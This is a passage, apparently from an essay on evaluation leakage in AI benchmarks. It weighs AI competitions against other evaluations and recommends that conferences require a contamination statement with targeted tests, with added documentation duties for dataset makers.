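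AI competitions go furthest to prevent leakage. The organiser sets new tasks and tests all entrants under the same rules. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that the field should value their results highly because leakage is so hard to avoid in other evaluations. Competitions suit questions that many teams want to answer at the same time, but they are less useful to a researcher who wants to know how one model handles an existing set of medical records.

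For a conference choosing a rule now, the statement with targeted tests seems the best of the four options. It requires authors to report only what they know or can find out, and it concentrates the more demanding work on claims that exposure could overturn. Dataset tracks could add the duty on benchmark makers with little extra work, since they already require structured documentation. Neither measure can do much for benchmarks like MMLU, which have been public for years and whose makers can no longer shuffle or withhold anything, but authors who need evidence of a new ability can choose a newer dataset.
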